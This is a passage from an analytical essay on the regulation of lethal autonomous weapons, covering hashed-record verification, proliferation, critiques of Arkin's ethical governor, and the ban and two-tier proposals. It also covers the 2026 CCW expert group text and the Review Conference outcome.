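In 2013 the physicist Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, a co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, proposed checking how states use their weapons instead of trying to establish what the weapons can do. An identified person would have to approve each attack, and the army would keep a record of what that person saw and did. The army would then compute a hash of the record, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters even one pixel, and send it to an international body while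 keeping the record itself secret. If another state later challenged the attack, the army would have to produce the record, and inspectors could recompute the code to see whether it matched.

The scheme protects military secrets, because nobody can reconstruct the images from the code. But a matching code proves only that the record has not changed since the army sealed it. An army could program its drones to generate fake approvals, or fail to register some attacks. Inspectors could look for strikes with no code, but this would be very difficult in a war like the one in Ukraine, where drones attack constantly and both sides destroy the evidence.

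The scheme doesn't require a ban, either. A sealed record could also include the governor's active rules, its value of τ and the necessity number at the moment of firing. But a ban would make inspection simpler, because inspectors would only have to determine whether a person approved the attack. To judge a governed robot, they would also have to decide whether τ was high enough and whether the target's necessity number was right, and the laws of war give no figures for either.

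Some arms control works without inspectors. A 1995 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons bans lasers designed to blind people permanently, and armies have largely avoided such lasers even though the protocol has no inspection system. But armies gave up little by accepting that ban. Autonomy is far more useful to them, since it lets a drone finish its attack after the enemy has jammed the radio link.

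### Rivals and armed groups

Fear of what other states will do can start an arms race even if every government would prefer to avoid one. In November 2025 a General Assembly resolution listed an arms race among the dangers of autonomous weapons, along with miscalculation, a lower threshold for conflict, and proliferation to "unauthorized recipients and non-State actors". Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) reproduces the passage.

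A governor would do little to prevent proliferation. An armed group that captured a governed robot could try to wipe its software and keep the hardware, or copy the part that recognises people and discard the part that forbids attacks. Encryption and tamper-resistant chips would make this harder. But a group could also make a weapon with no governor by buying a commercial drone, fitting it with explosives and adding recognition software from the internet.

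The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) warns that states and armed groups may acquire, modify or misuse autonomous weapons that target people, as they have with other weapons. It also expects such weapons to appear outside wars, in policing, crime and terrorism. Anews reports that the UN human rights office gave states a similar warning before their November conference, and said that only a prohibition would stop these weapons from becoming easier for armed groups and criminals to get.

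A prohibition probably couldn't do that much, because armed groups don't sign treaties. The landmine treaty nearly ended the legal trade in anti-personnel mines, but armed groups still make their own. A treaty on autonomous weapons might likewise stop the supply of factory-made weapons and do much less about homemade ones. It might do even less than the landmine treaty, because software costs nothing to copy.

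### The smoke-screen charge

Some critics call research like Arkin's an "ethical smoke-screen" that does harm even if the researchers are sincere. They argue that the promise of lawful robots reassures voters and politicians, armies buy the robots, and the ethical software comes late, works badly or never arrives. Alston makes a milder version of the charge when he complains that the research soothes consciences.

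There is some evidence that governments use the promise in this way. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia's delegate said that autonomous weapons had big advantages under the laws of war and could reduce harm, and that Russia saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of the meeting, contains nothing about how Russia's own weapons would achieve this. Russia was using a comparative claim like Arkin's to argue against binding rules, without describing a governor like his.

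But armies hardly seem to have needed a smoke-screen to develop autonomous weapons. Russia and Ukraine have put more autonomy into their drones because jamming makes piloted ones fail, and they did not wait for ethicists to approve. If the weapons would have come anyway, research on restraining them has probably done little to speed their arrival. A governor could also save lives even if its promoters exaggerate what it can do.

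Arkin's support for a moratorium also counts against the idea that his work simply clears the way for the weapons. In 2013 Heyns asked every state to suspend the testing, production, transfer and use of lethal autonomous robots until states had agreed on a framework for them. Arkin endorsed the idea of a moratorium and regarded a 2012 Pentagon directive as close to one already. His moratorium would last only until the robots met international standards.

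A moratorium that lasts until robots can follow the laws of war would require someone to decide when they can. An army that wants to deploy a robot should not make that decision, and no international body has the tests or the authority to make it. A moratorium would also be as hard to verify as a ban.

### A ban, limits or existing law

Anderson and Waxman also object that a ban could lead to more deaths, since it would apply even if robots turned out to spare civilians whom soldiers would have killed. Schmitt similarly thinks that states know too little about future weapons to outlaw them now, and that with a ban they would give up uses that might reduce civilian harm.

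A ban would sacrifice fewer of the robots' benefits if armies gave soldiers the same software to check each shot. It would sacrifice the most where a person has no time to decide, as when missiles are approaching a ship, and a ban that covered automatic defences against them would be hard to justify.

This may be why few of the main campaigners still ask for a complete ban. In 2012, Human Rights Watch wanted to prohibit all fully autonomous weapons. In a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots before the November conference, Human Rights Watch (2026) called for a treaty that prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the others. Diplomats call this the two-tier approach, and it is also the Red Cross's policy.

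In its August paper, the ICRC proposes a treaty that would forbid any autonomous weapon that a person's presence, proximity or contact can trigger, or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not pose a significant risk to civilians and to wounded or surrendering soldiers. The remaining weapons could attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. A tank is much less likely to change its status than a civilian bus, which may be a lawful target while it carries troops in the morning but could be full of commuters by the afternoon.

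The third option is to rely on the laws of war as they stand, together with each state's own reviews of its new weapons. The policies lead to different results for different weapons:

| Weapon | Complete ban | ICRC's two-tier approach | Existing law and reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun that shoots down missiles | Depends on how the treaty defines autonomy | Allowed, with limits | Allowed |
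| Harpy hunting military radars | Depends on the definition | Allowed, with limits on area, duration and setting | Allowed if each use is lawful |
| Drone that attacks any vehicle carrying troops, including buses | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed if it can tell when a bus is a lawful target |
| Arkin's robot rifleman with a perfect governor | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed if it passes review |
| Weapon whose effects nobody can predict or limit | Forbidden | Forbidden | Already unlawful to use |

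The real disagreement with Arkin is in the fourth row. Existing law would allow his robot if it performed well enough, while the ICRC's ban on targeting people would forbid it however well it performed. The ban is practical because nobody would have to calculate how accurate the robot must be. But it would also forbid the robot in the rare places where the only people were enemy soldiers, and there the case for the ban rests more on mercy and dignity than on protecting civilians.

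The best-known national policy is the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require someone to approve each attack, although people often assume it does. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before formal development begins and again before the weapons enter service. Weapons that defend bases and ships against incoming attacks under an operator's supervision are exempt from this senior review if they do not target people. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need, but cannot waive the legal review.

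Such a policy can be stricter than a treaty that every state has to accept, and a government can improve or loosen it quickly. Other states have no vote on the changes and usually no access to the reviews, so the directive has the same weakness as the governor: it restrains the army only as long as the army's own government wants it to.

### "Control and human judgment"

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has 128 parties, which decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons, without settling whether it would be binding. The group met for 30 days over three years and officially adopted its text on 4 September 2026. The chair had proposed stopping the clock, and the delegates finished in the early hours of 5 September.

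The text defines an autonomous weapon by what it can do, not by what its designers intended, so a state can't escape the definition by saying that it normally keeps a person in charge. The exception for weapons that attack only a "specific group of targets" chosen by people caused more trouble. OhmyNews' *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다* (2026), a South Korean campaigner's account of the talks, says that Pakistan feared an army could treat everyone who matched a profile as one such group. The chair answered that the phrase means a group that the attackers have identified themselves, such as a particular formation. If the weapon picks its own targets from a category, the definition still covers it.

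The hardest argument was about human control, which means that a person has enough knowledge, time and authority over an attack for it to be that person's decision. States dispute the exact standard. Earlier drafts required "human judgment and control", which the final text changed to "control and human judgment", and the delegates debated the difference at length.

Israel said in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the talks, that readers might take the old phrase, which put judgment first, to require continuous human control while the weapon operates. The United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea also backed the new word order, according to OhmyNews. Egypt objected that under the new order a state could claim to comply just by building a safety device into the machine. Ireland, Norway, Pakistan, Brazil and China also preferred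 to keep judgment first.

Singapore raised a practical problem with a related proposal to keep people able to act on their judgment for as long as the weapon was operating. An air defence system may have only seconds to react, too little time for anyone to intervene meaningfully. The ICRC agreed that the law doesn't necessarily require direct control of the weapon. In its view, the law requires people to control the weapon's effects in a specific attack, which they can do beforehand by limiting the targets, area and time.

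Ireland and Norway did not get the word order they wanted, but they did get an extra sentence. Under that sentence, however control is exercised, people need to use their judgment to decide which measures the laws of war require, and "to implement such measures in practice". This partly answers Egypt, because an ethical governor could be one of the measures but not the whole of human control. People would still have to decide whether it was enough for the attack they were planning. They would not have to approve each target, though, so a robot with a good ethical governor could probably satisfy the text.

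The group also dropped much of what the critics wanted. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that weakened the text. The final version does not mention ethics or the design and development of the weapons. It covers only the laws of war, which leaves out the human rights rules that apply to policing. It also drops the call for weapons to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Without those qualities, a commander cannot foresee what a weapon will do, and investigators may be unable to work out why it acted as it did.

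One deleted paragraph, the provision most relevant to proliferation, would have barred states from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war. In another United Nations transcript, the chair told delegates that some of them would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already had. So he removed the paragraph and left the matter for possible future negotiations.

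### Two more years

Most states wanted to go further. On 6 November 2025 the General Assembly's First Committee, on which every UN member sits, voted 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, for a resolution urging the experts to finish their text "with a view to future negotiation". In October 2026, 163 states backed a new resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed that the parties to the Convention begin those negotiations.

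The parties began their five-yearly Review Conference in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and finished early on 21 November without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty. Instead, they gave the expert group a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate" an instrument. The conference's president said some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. In 2028 the group is to recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol or something weaker.

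The United States and Russia were the main opponents of binding rules. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that both prefer national guidelines. Russia argues that the laws of war already apply in full, and that each state should decide for itself what form human control takes. At the September preparatory meeting, the United States asked for more time to work out how existing rules apply, and for states to voluntarily share information about their practice. Turkey, which has also rejected any step towards a binding instrument, did not want the talks to create duties beyond those it already has. India did not reject a treaty outright at that meeting, but it warned against stigmatising new technology and said states face different security realities.

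An Associated Press report carried by WFTV (2026) gives a blunter explanation: the leading developers of these weapons want fewer restrictions. Both explanations can be true, since a government can sincerely think the law is adequate and also find that convenient. But being at war does not by itself make a state oppose new rules. Ukraine, which relies on drones as heavily as any country, was among the states that supported a protocol or were willing to accept one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

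The supporters have other routes. Under Article 8 of the Convention, a majority of the parties can force a conference to negotiate a new protocol. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) puts the number needed at 65. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 70 parties in favour of moving to negotiations. That would be enough, but some of them might not want to defy the major powers so openly. The article also requires states to adopt a new protocol the same way they adopted the Convention, which was by consensus, so a majority could start negotiations and still be unable to get a protocol adopted.

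The General Assembly could start its own negotiations, or willing states could meet outside the United Nations, as they did for the treaties on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. At the September preparatory meeting, South Africa, which wants negotiations, warned that splitting the talks among several forums could deepen divisions between states. India prefers the Convention because it brings the major military powers together with a wider membership. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine or cluster munitions treaties.

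A treaty without the main producers would do little about the rivalry in the table of scores. If Ireland renounced military robots, a state that fears Russian ones would be no safer. But such a treaty would bind the companies and armies of the countries that joined, and might make it harder for others to buy or sell the weapons openly. It could also include the ban on targeting people that the September text lacks, since the states that objected to the ban would not be there to remove it.
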